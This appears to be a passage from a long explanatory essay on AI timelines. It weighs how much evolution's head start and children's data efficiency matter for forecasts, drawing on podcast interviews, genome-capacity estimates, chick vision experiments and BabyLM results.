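Patel asked Amodei why companies then build exercises to teach models how to use Slack, a workplace messaging program. If models learn so well from their prompts, they should pick that up on the job. Amodei answered that developers want the exercises to be varied enough for the model to generalise. He said they don't intend to cover every skill, just as they don't expect pretraining to cover every sentence.

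Karpathy is less happy with what models learn in pretraining. He told Patel that the network picks up both facts and general procedures for solving problems and learning from a prompt. He would like to keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too heavily and do badly on tasks that go beyond what is on the internet.

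In the same conversation Patel argued that evolution gives animals a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Zador makes the related point that the genome can pass on only a compact set of wiring rules, so selection may have favoured rules that work in many situations. Developers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy most or all of its weights, so no similar limit favours weights that work in many situations.

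The two forecasts therefore differ on whether a huge stock of knowledge can make up for weak learning after pretraining. Amodei thinks it largely can, while Karpathy expects researchers to need years to supply what is missing. The comparison with animals doesn't settle the matter, because every mammal relies on learning that lasts, but none starts life with the knowledge a model gets from pretraining on internet text. Amodei's forecast could also prove right if developers solve continual learning, which he sees a good chance of them doing within a year or two.

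Programming is his best evidence that models can manage without learning on the job. He told Patel that he seldom hears people complain that a coding model hasn't spent a year at their company, because the model can read the company's code in its prompt. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. Patel still hires people to pick the best clips from his transcripts, although the task involves only text. He rated a model's work on this task at about seven out of ten, but said he can't help the model improve over time as he could an employee.

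Karpathy's decade also includes time to make AI reliable, which has little to do with evolution. He describes a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three of these steps. At that pace, a system that works 90% of the time would need another seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. This makes a decade plausible for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. But Karpathy didn't derive his estimate this way. He told Patel it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

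### Squirrels don't go to school

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, denies that imitating text gives a model a useful start. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that a language model learns what a person said in a given situation, but animals never get this kind of lesson. They act, see what follows and adjust. An infant waving its arms has no examples of the correct way to wave them. He also argues that a model trained to predict text has no goal in the world, so nothing in its training makes one reply right and another wrong. If there is no right answer, he says, the model can't have prior knowledge of it.

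Sutton claims that imitation is not a basic way in which animals learn, and he has found a real difference between animal learning and pretraining. Even a young songbird, which seems to learn by imitation, hears only the adult's song. It can't observe the muscle movements that produced the song, so it has to find them by practising. Sutton makes the same point about babies, who may want to copy a sound but have no examples of what to do with their mouths. A language model gets the equivalent of the movements, because the next word in the text is the output it should have produced.

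The difference weakens the comparison with evolution less, because natural selection doesn't show an animal the right answer either. The comparison is about what a learner already has when it begins to learn from experience, and two very different processes could both give it a good start. Karpathy makes a similar point in his answer to Sutton. He would love to see a single algorithm that learns everything from scratch, but he isn't sure one exists, and he says animals aren't an example because evolution has already prepared them.

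Karpathy also has some practical evidence that such a start matters. At OpenAI, years before good language models existed, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and the agents work much better. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel makes the same argument about mathematics. Developers used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he says they couldn't have done so without first training the models on human text.

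Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. The history of Go programs gives his view some support. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero played better without using any.

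Patel accepts this but points out that AlphaGo was already better than any human player. He borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuels, which can't last forever but were still necessary to get from water wheels to solar panels. This view is more useful for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. Even if Sutton is right that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually surpass language models, language models could reach human level first.

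Patel does see one way the comparison with evolution might count against language models. Evolution produced an agent that learns from rewards and can also imitate when that is useful. Developers work in the opposite order, starting with a pure imitator and then using rewards to turn it into an agent with goals, and he admits that this may not work. He also agrees with Sutton that the models can't learn continually, need far too much data and depend on a supply of human text that will run out.

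### Moravec's paradox

Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a small veneer. Moravec had called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in 1988, in a passage that Zador quotes. He said that reasoning works only because it rests on a billion years of experience in perceiving and moving. In his view, humans find reasoning hard because it is new to them, and find seeing and walking easy because they are so good at both.

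Moravec's paradox is that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Programmers got computers to play good draughts long before anyone could give a robot the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. As a forecast, the paradox implies that the abilities evolution refined for longest will be the hardest to build. Moravec guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, or about 4,000 generations. If selection adds five bits per generation, the rate assumed earlier for the human line, it could have added only 2.5 kilobytes in that time. Selection has been improving eyes and limbs for hundreds of millions of years.

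Mathematics and programming fit the forecast well. Both are far too recent for natural selection to have adapted the brain to them much, and models had reached olympiad gold by 2025. By February 2026, according to Amodei, some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. Continual learning also fits. Patel remarked to Sutton that all mammals have it and AI systems don't, even though AI systems can solve mathematical problems that almost no animal can. If the pattern holds, Amodei's hope of solving continual learning within a year or two looks optimistic.

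Self-driving cars are one of the longest-running tests of AI on physical skills. Driving is new, but it depends on old abilities, such as judging distances and guessing where another creature is about to go. Karpathy told Patel that a Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and that he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. In October 2025 he still thought the work was nowhere near done, since companies were running few cars and, he believed, relied on remote operators more than passengers might expect. Karpathy blames the delay on how serious the consequences of mistakes are, which makes it weaker evidence for Moravec than it first appears. He expects the same problem to slow down serious software engineering, a skill that evolution did not shape.

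Expectations for robots vary widely. Researchers at the 2025 workshop that Fellous and colleagues describe were still asking how to design robots with guaranteed safety, and whether layers of control like those in the brain and spinal cord would make them more flexible. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that robotics would start to work much sooner than people expect, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If he is right, the lag that Moravec described could be short.

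Vision is harder to reconcile with the forecast. Neural networks became good at labelling photographs after 2012, years before any of them could write a decent page. Labelling photographs is only a small part of what animals use their eyes for, but vision is among the oldest animal abilities, so a forecaster who relied on evolutionary age would have expected labelling to come after language.

### Or is it the data?

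A simpler explanation for the same order could be that machines first learn whatever people have recorded in large quantities. The internet contains trillions of words, a great deal of working code and billions of photographs, but almost no record of the forces in a hand as it ties a shoelace. Computers can also run a program or check a formal proof in moments, while a robot that drops a cup has to wait for it to fall and then for a person to clean up before it can try again.

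The shortage of robot data is large. Patel estimates that language models train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. A thousand robots working day and night would take 30 years to record 30,000 years of experience. For some skills, simulation can produce this experience much faster. In 2020, for example, engineers at ETH Zurich described a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation and could then cross mud, snow and rubble.

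| Ability | Age in evolution | Material for training | What machines have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Hundreds of millions of years | Plentiful | Became good at it after 2012 |
| Walking on rough ground | Hundreds of millions of years | Plentiful in simulation | Crossed mud, snow and rubble by 2020 |
| Driving in traffic | New, but relies on old abilities | Plentiful for ordinary roads, scarce for rare events | First drives in the 1980s; still few driverless cars in 2025 |
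| Contest mathematics | Too recent for much selection | Plentiful, and often easy to check | Olympiad gold by 2025 |
| Learning a job over months | Rests on an ability that all mammals have | Hardly any record of how people do it | Missing from the models that Patel discussed in 2025 |

Data supply fits these cases better than age does, mainly because of photographs and walking. It is least convincing for learning a job, where models may lack a method rather than examples. Five cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence for any rule.

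The two explanations overlap because people write down what they have to teach. People learn to reach for a cup without instruction, through a combination of evolution and experience in infancy. The oldest skills are therefore often the least written about, so age would partly predict the order even if data supply were the direct cause.

The two explanations of what holds robots back lead to different forecasts for a company about to collect a great deal of robot data. If the main obstacle is a lack of data, its robots should improve about as quickly as language models did when developers gave them more text, and a machine that can load any dishwasher may be only a few years behind one that can do mathematics. If the obstacle is evolution's long refinement of movement, the same amount of data will help much less. Forecasters can start to tell which explanation is right by measuring how much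 a robot's error rate on unfamiliar tasks falls each time its training data doubles.

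## How much a genome can specify and what newborns can do

Almost any head start that evolution gives a child has to come through the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds at most two bits, which limits the genome to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of a compact disc. A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Recording one bit about each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

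A wiring list would also have to specify which cells each synapse connects, and picking one neuron out of ten billion takes another 33 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the connections of the human cortex alone would need at least 10^15 bits. A small animal's wiring can fit in its genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

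The genome therefore cannot specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has even less room for wiring instructions than these figures suggest, because much of the sequence is close to random and the rest must also encode how to build the body.

### What a short program can do

The size of the genome limits how much arbitrary detail a brain can inherit, but a small genome can still build an elaborate brain, so its size doesn't show that babies are born knowing little. Development follows rules instead of a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and can wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres find their targets by the molecules on other cells' surfaces, and many brain regions repeat one small circuit thousands of times. Similarly, a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, but no short program can print a telephone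 directory, because the numbers in it follow no rule.

Some inherited abilities are quite specific. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice that react to a looming shape, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and human fetuses that recognise face-like patterns.

A genome can also influence what an animal learns and when it learns it. A circuit that makes sweet things pleasant takes little information to specify, and it can guide an animal's learning for its whole life. In imprinting, a chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees, but only during a short period after hatching.

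The developing body produces some of its own training data. Before birth, bursts of activity called retinal waves sweep across the eye's light-sensitive layer. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings taken from recordings of chicks. They used up to 160,000 of the resulting images to train small vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. The networks started from random weights and had no labels. Training made their internal descriptions more alike for images from the same 300 milliseconds and less alike for images further apart in time.

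The trained networks had three features that neuroscientists find in newborn animals. Their early layers sorted lines by angle, their later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and each layer drew on a wider area of the picture than the one before. None of these features appeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the images. The experiment shows that a genome could replace a long wiring plan with a general learner and a simple source of practice images. The researchers go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, because genes build the cells that produce the waves, and the researchers chose the learning method and the time window.

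### How fast selection adds information

Selection has probably filled only part of the genome's capacity with useful information. But Hledík, Barton and Tkačik show in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) that the rate of five bits per generation assumed earlier for the human line is not a hard limit.

They measure information by how far selection moves a population from where chance alone would take it. If selection reliably fixes one DNA letter that would otherwise be random, it adds two bits. They prove that the gain in one generation cannot exceed k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents, and C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. An individual's relative fitness is its expected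 number of offspring divided by the population's average.

For example, in a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.1, the ceiling is about 1,400 bits per generation. That is nearly 300 times the earlier figure, though real populations may stay far below the ceiling. Some older calculations gave much lower limits because they left out the role of chance. If only the carriers of one variant can breed, the variant takes over at once, but selection gains just one bit per unit of C. If selection only slightly improves the variant's odds, it can gain up to N bits per unit. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the physicist David MacKay showed that selection also gains information faster when sex recombines parents' genes.

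Hledík and colleagues simulated 1,000 sites in the genomes of 40 individuals, with each good variant giving a 1% advantage. Selection maintained about 0.09 bits of information per site, which would be hard to notice at any single site, but the total was 88 bits. Counting only the strongly selected sites would have missed nearly all of this information.

Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA gives another rough ceiling on the information added on the human line. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and around half of those changes happened on the human line. At two bits each, that half comes to about four megabytes, though most of the changes probably had no effect. Four megabytes is well above the 150 kilobytes that five bits per generation would give, but less than 1% of the genome's capacity.

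### A network that generates another network

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Anthony Zador, tested how much skill a short description can pass on. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label to represent the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. It had too few weights to memorise every connection, so it had to learn general rules.

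The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the large one's weights. The small network's output became the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits. They then measured how well the large network performed with the generated weights, before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
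|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained network's | About twice the untrained score |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on the digits and the photographs, so the small network had passed on most of the skill. It had not passed on an ability to learn faster, because the generated photograph network started with higher accuracy but then improved along the same curve as one that began from random weights. If what people inherit is like this, developers can make up for its absence with more training. An inherited learning method better than gradient descent would be harder to replace.

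The compressed weights sometimes helped with a new task. Those from the photographs sped up learning to read house numbers as much as a full copy of the trained network did, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on, but those from the digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. In another test, a simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often moved by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. After nearly five-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt and adapted sooner when the researchers raised gravity by half. Compression seems to have removed tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

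The researchers estimate that the human cortex would need compression of 100,000-fold to a million-fold, far more than they achieved. They argue that larger networks should compress better, because the length of each neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their method also allows a network's learning to alter the genome it passes on, which cannot happen in animals. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of skilled networks exist, but not how much searching natural selection would need to find them.

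### Chicks with one object to look at

Chicks are good subjects for testing what is inborn because they can see and walk on their first day and don't need a parent. In a 2013 study by the psychologist Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and each lived alone in a white box with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on one of the screens, and they imprinted on it.

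In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one. Both appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised their object from all the new angles, even when the unfamiliar object's image was closer to what they had seen before. Wood concluded that newborn brains already have machinery for recognising objects.

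His group later tested whether a network with no such machinery could learn the same thing. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the box in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a camera on the head of a virtual animal. They trained vision transformers on these images by the same time-based method they later used for the retinal waves. They then froze each network, added a simple classifier, trained it to distinguish the two objects at 11 ranges of viewing angles, and tested it on a twelfth. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better, and the largest networks needed no more images than the smaller ones.

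In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on convolutional networks. These networks have some useful structure before training, because they are built to process nearby pixels together and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Guessing would give 50%. An untrained network with ten layers scored 60%, and one with 34 layers scored 76%. With one training method, the smaller network rose to 89%, while the larger one gained only about four points. Built-in structure and learning were therefore partly interchangeable. Most of the networks that learned from the order of the images also did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks. Wood and his colleagues withdrew his original conclusion and now argue that a newborn needs only general machinery for learning from sequences.

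The comparison favours the networks in one respect, because their classifiers learned from labelled images of both objects, whereas each chick had seen only one object and had no labels. When the labelled images covered only one range of angles, the classifiers still did well, and the transformers were about level with the chicks. The researchers also ran a test without labels, in which the networks had to reconstruct images and were expected to do better when the object was familiar. Nearly all of them did, but the largest transformer showed no clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar objects.

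The amount of experience is also hard to match. The researchers assume that an animal takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, so they equate 80,000 images with about four hours of a chick's life. But they showed the transformers each image 100 times. That makes eight million presentations, compared with the roughly three million images a chick takes in during its first week by the same assumptions.

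These experiments show that learning is enough for this task, but not that chicks do it by learning. Experiments on chicks suggest that learning matters a great deal. Chicks fail to develop normal recognition if the object they grow up with moves too fast or too jerkily. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, they also fail to recognise line drawings of objects that they recognise when the surfaces are visible. But their urge to stay near the object is inborn, and the networks had nothing like it.

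### Core knowledge or learning from scratch

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people are born with several separate systems for understanding the world, including systems for objects, number and geometry. She calls these systems core knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, and then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped against it, apparently because they expected the box to still be there.

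However, infants could have learned this by five months. At ten images a second for 12 hours a day, a five-month-old has seen about 65 million images. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that networks can learn intuitive physics from ordinary video without labels.

Tests on newborns are stronger evidence for Spelke's view. In 2009, Véronique Izard, Spelke and their colleagues played babies a few days old sequences of either four or twelve sounds. The babies looked longer at pictures with as many shapes as they had heard sounds. They can't have learned this from months of looking at the world. Their sense of number was crude, though, since they could tell four from twelve but not four from eight.

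Steven Byrnes gives learning a much larger role. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the brain's volume exists only to run algorithms that start with no useful content, like a network with random weights or an empty memory. This part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus. He calls the remainder, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the steering subsystem. It is largely hardwired and supplies reflexes, drives and the rewards that direct learning in the rest of the brain.

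*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, offers some anatomical support. Whole-brain maps show that the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, even though the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. We would expect this if the genome uses much of its limited information to specify small, custom-built circuits and fills the rest of the brain with copies of a few designs. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* adds that evolution may have built many different training signals, each teaching a different part of the cortex.

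A system that learns from scratch can still have a strong inductive bias. A convolutional network has random weights before training, yet the 34-layer one already scored 76% on the chicks' task. A brain that learns from scratch can also have abilities at birth, since it can learn from retinal waves before then. Much of what Spelke finds in infants could therefore fit Byrnes's account. For example, a crude detector in the brainstem could make a baby look at faces, and the cortex could then learn from what the baby sees. The newborns' sense of number is harder to explain this way. Byrnes would have to attribute it to the steering subsystem or to learning in the womb.

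Even if Byrnes's 90% figure is right, it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to copy people's inborn abilities. The steering subsystem could take up a small fraction of the brain and still hold most of the information that engineers lack.

### What this means for the lifetime anchor

Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor implies that training would take about 10^24 FLOP, given a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. This estimate is credible if little of what people are born with matters for intelligence, or if engineers can easily replace it. Llama 3 was trained with more computation than that and did not reach human level. On this reading, it fell short mostly because its algorithm or training signals were not good enough.

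If people's inborn content is important and hard to copy, the unadjusted anchor is too low. Cotra raised it a thousandfold partly because of this possibility.

We can't tell which of these readings is right from the size of the genome. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 180 times the capacity of the human genome. A model therefore has plenty of room for whatever people inherit, but even a short piece of information can be very hard to find. A random 16-character password takes up only 16 bytes and is practically impossible to guess. Evolution by natural selection was easier than guessing a password because it could keep each small improvement, but it still took an enormous number of trials.

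Some inborn abilities are probably harder to replace in training than others. Networks can learn to detect edges and recognise objects from fairly modest data, so making up for the lack of inborn help with these takes little extra compute. The drives that guide what a child attends to over 20 years may be harder to replace, because nobody has a full description of them and developers may not know which ones matter. If finding a good set of reward signals took a thousand trials, each as long as a human childhood, the search alone would take 10^27 FLOP. It would take much less if developers could reject most of the bad sets early or test them on small models.

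## Why people learn from far less data than language models

Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), and a typical child doesn't hear that many until early adolescence. Estimates range from six million words by age five for a child who hears little speech to 400 million by age 20 for someone who reads constantly.

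Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the child's 100 million. This is well above the usual gap, which Warstadt and colleagues put at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

People may need less data because they are born with a useful inductive bias, have a better learning algorithm, or learn from experience that is richer than text. The comparison may also be unfair, because developers want a model to know far more than any person does. Qwen3's training text, for example, covers more than a hundred languages. Each explanation leads to a different forecast, so it matters how much of the gap in data each one accounts for.

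### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allows ten bytes a second for each fibre, which makes about 10^15 bytes in total. He compares this with the ten trillion tokens used to train the largest language models, which at two bytes each come to 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data.

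LeCun's later figures give the child less of an advantage. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and a four-year-old's visual experience at about the same. The calculation gives that result if each optic nerve fibre carries one byte a second. Some estimates are lower still, at one to ten megabits a second for both optic nerves together. Over four years, that comes to between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes, while the Qwen3 text comes to 7 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes per token. Depending on the estimate, the child may have had anywhere from a tenth as much data as the model to 16 times as much.

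Either way, the gap is nowhere near 270,000-fold. This is a good reply to the claim that a three-year-old is cleverer than a language model despite a tiny training set. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) also disputes that claim. But the reply doesn't explain how children learn language from so few words, because children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to talk. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that such children even learn sensible meanings for words like "look" and "see".

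Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. LeCun regards this as an advantage, because a learner can practise by predicting one part of a scene from another. Such practice may teach a child how objects move, but it is hard to see how it would teach grammar.

### Language models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The model may go over the same text several times, which a child can't do, except perhaps by remembering it. Since 2025 the organisers have limited training to about ten passes, because entrants with enough computing power for many more had an advantage.

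One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results over several years. The best system, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

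Ten times as much text added only five points, so the network had learned most of this grammar from the first 10 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta had trained on many thousands of times more text. For ordinary grammar, then, most of the gap disappears when models are tested only on what a child knows. Models presumably learn facts, styles and languages that no child has to learn from much of the extra text.

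Models do much worse on rules that children seldom hear examples of. English speakers know that "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" is wrong, though hardly anyone has corrected them for saying it. A small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such cases. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and it did not improve with 50 million words, which is about what a child has heard by the age of five. Several studies that Bazin and colleagues cite report that children handle grammar much as adults do by that age.

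These small models also hardly learn in context, a shortfall that matters more for forecasting. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test entries by giving them examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably use the examples. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed to learn in context appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard far fewer words can learn a new board game when somebody explains the rules. Breadth of knowledge can't explain this difference, because learning a game takes hardly any knowledge.

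New methods have so far narrowed the gap only a little. In the competition's 100-million-word track in 2025, the best new entry averaged 36.6 over all the tests, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner and now a baseline, averaged 43.5. But in the 10-million-word track, a model made up of several specialised parts averaged 42.3, against 37.4 for the best baseline. The 2026 edition adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Its workshop is planned for late October 2026, so there are no results yet.

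The competition also offers some evidence on whether children need less data because their experience is richer. Entrants could train on captioned pictures as well as text, or use a larger model as a teacher. In the winning system of the teaching track, the small model continued a story, and a Llama model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. But no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' baselines, and none that used a teacher beat the best models trained on text alone. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives these results as one reason for dropping the separate tracks for pictures and teaching.

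The kind of text seems to matter little too. Small models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of input children get.

These are poor substitutes for a parent who holds up a cup and waits for the baby to reach for it, and knowing what a cup is wouldn't raise a score on a grammar test. Still, children can learn a language with little personal attention. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, adults seldom speak directly to young children, but the children learn the language anyway.

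### Giving a network a head start

Researchers can't remove a child's inborn bias to see what difference it makes, but they can try to add one to a network. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They wrote a program that generates artificial languages, each defined by a rule for which strings of letters are allowed. In one, a valid string is one or more copies of AB, so AB and ABAB are allowed but ABA is not. The program is more likely to generate languages with short rules, and the researchers wanted to give the network the same bias.

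The researchers used Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the method that Pope discussed. In each round, the inner loop trained a copy of the network on a small sample of one artificial language, and the outer loop adjusted the original network's starting weights based on the copy's errors on other strings. After 25,000 rounds, they tested the network on 56 new languages. A network of the same design without this training needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same score.

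The head start helped much less in English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. The network with the head start scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4, when they used small networks and only about 270,000 words. An inductive bias matters most when data are scarce, and this one came from languages with at most ten symbols. The researchers don't claim that people acquired their own biases this way.

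In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths's network only started from convenient weights, which further training could undo, and never acquired a preference for simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes over each sample. When Tarshish and colleagues continued for about 55, the network began to memorise its examples and did worse on new strings.

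They also tested it on a language in which some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end if it had up to 38 As, but predicted the end too early for every longer string. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose only to 45. A learner that had found the simple rule would have been right at any length, and this type of network can represent that rule.

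Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest that the network had instead gained useful mechanisms, such as a counter. They found that practice on a single artificial language could help as much as practice on 5,000, provided that the language encouraged the network to develop such a mechanism. If inborn bias in people is similar, a few small mechanisms could help a great deal, and they would fit easily into a genome with no room for a detailed grammar.

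None of this comes close to explaining the whole gap. If the tenfold saving carried over to English in full, a model would still need 27,000 times as many words as a child. Human biases may be far better than the one McCoy and Griffiths chose. Their experiment shows that built-in biases can save data, but it doesn't measure how much data evolution has saved people.

### Spending computation instead of data

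A child may also use far more computation per word than a language model. By Cotra's estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the age of five. The larger version of GPT-BERT in the 2025 competition has 120 million weights and read about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, so its training took about 10^18 FLOP. The child's brain had more than 100,000 times as much computation available for a similar number of words, not counting the model's repeats. Most of that computation was used for seeing, moving and staying alive, but if only one per cent was used for language, that would still be over a thousand times what the model used.

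While there was plenty of unused text, developers had little reason to use extra computation to learn more from the text they had already used. Part of the measured gap between people and language models may therefore reflect this choice rather than the minimum amount of data a network needs.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how to train a language model when text is limited but computation is not. Repeating the text eventually stops helping because the network memorises it. The researchers therefore used regularisation, which penalises a network for fitting its data too closely, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They also used distillation, in which a new network learns from the output of an old one. They then estimated the level the error would approach if computation kept increasing. They found that a model can benefit even from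 training on text generated by an earlier model that was trained on the same data, although this gives it no new information.

The result supports the idea that developers can gain some data efficiency by using more computation, but it doesn't establish that they can match a child's data efficiency this way. Extra computation helps only if the training method can use it. In the two text-only tracks of BabyLM in 2025, entries that used more computation didn't reliably score higher.

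### Algebra is too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap exists mainly because people have a better way of learning. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he grants that evolution has probably done a lot for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and don't see very much, so inherited preparation could explain that ability.

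But our ancestors never needed algebra or computer code. Sutskever concludes that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they may have "better machine learning, period". He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

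This is a good argument against a large inborn store of knowledge about particular subjects, but not against evolution's importance, because people also inherit their learning algorithm. Sutskever suggests that emotions are part of that inheritance. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may help people judge how well something is going before they see the final result. A student who feels that a proof isn't working can give up on it early, whereas a model scored only on its final answer has to finish before it gets any feedback. Emotions that evolved for other purposes could therefore make people better at mathematics.

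His premise is also weaker than it sounds. Nearly all children learn to talk without lessons, but algebra takes years of teaching, and many adults never master it. We would expect this difference if people inherited some preparation for speech and much less for algebra. Part of children's advantage over language models in learning language may therefore not extend to skills that humans developed recently, such as algebra.

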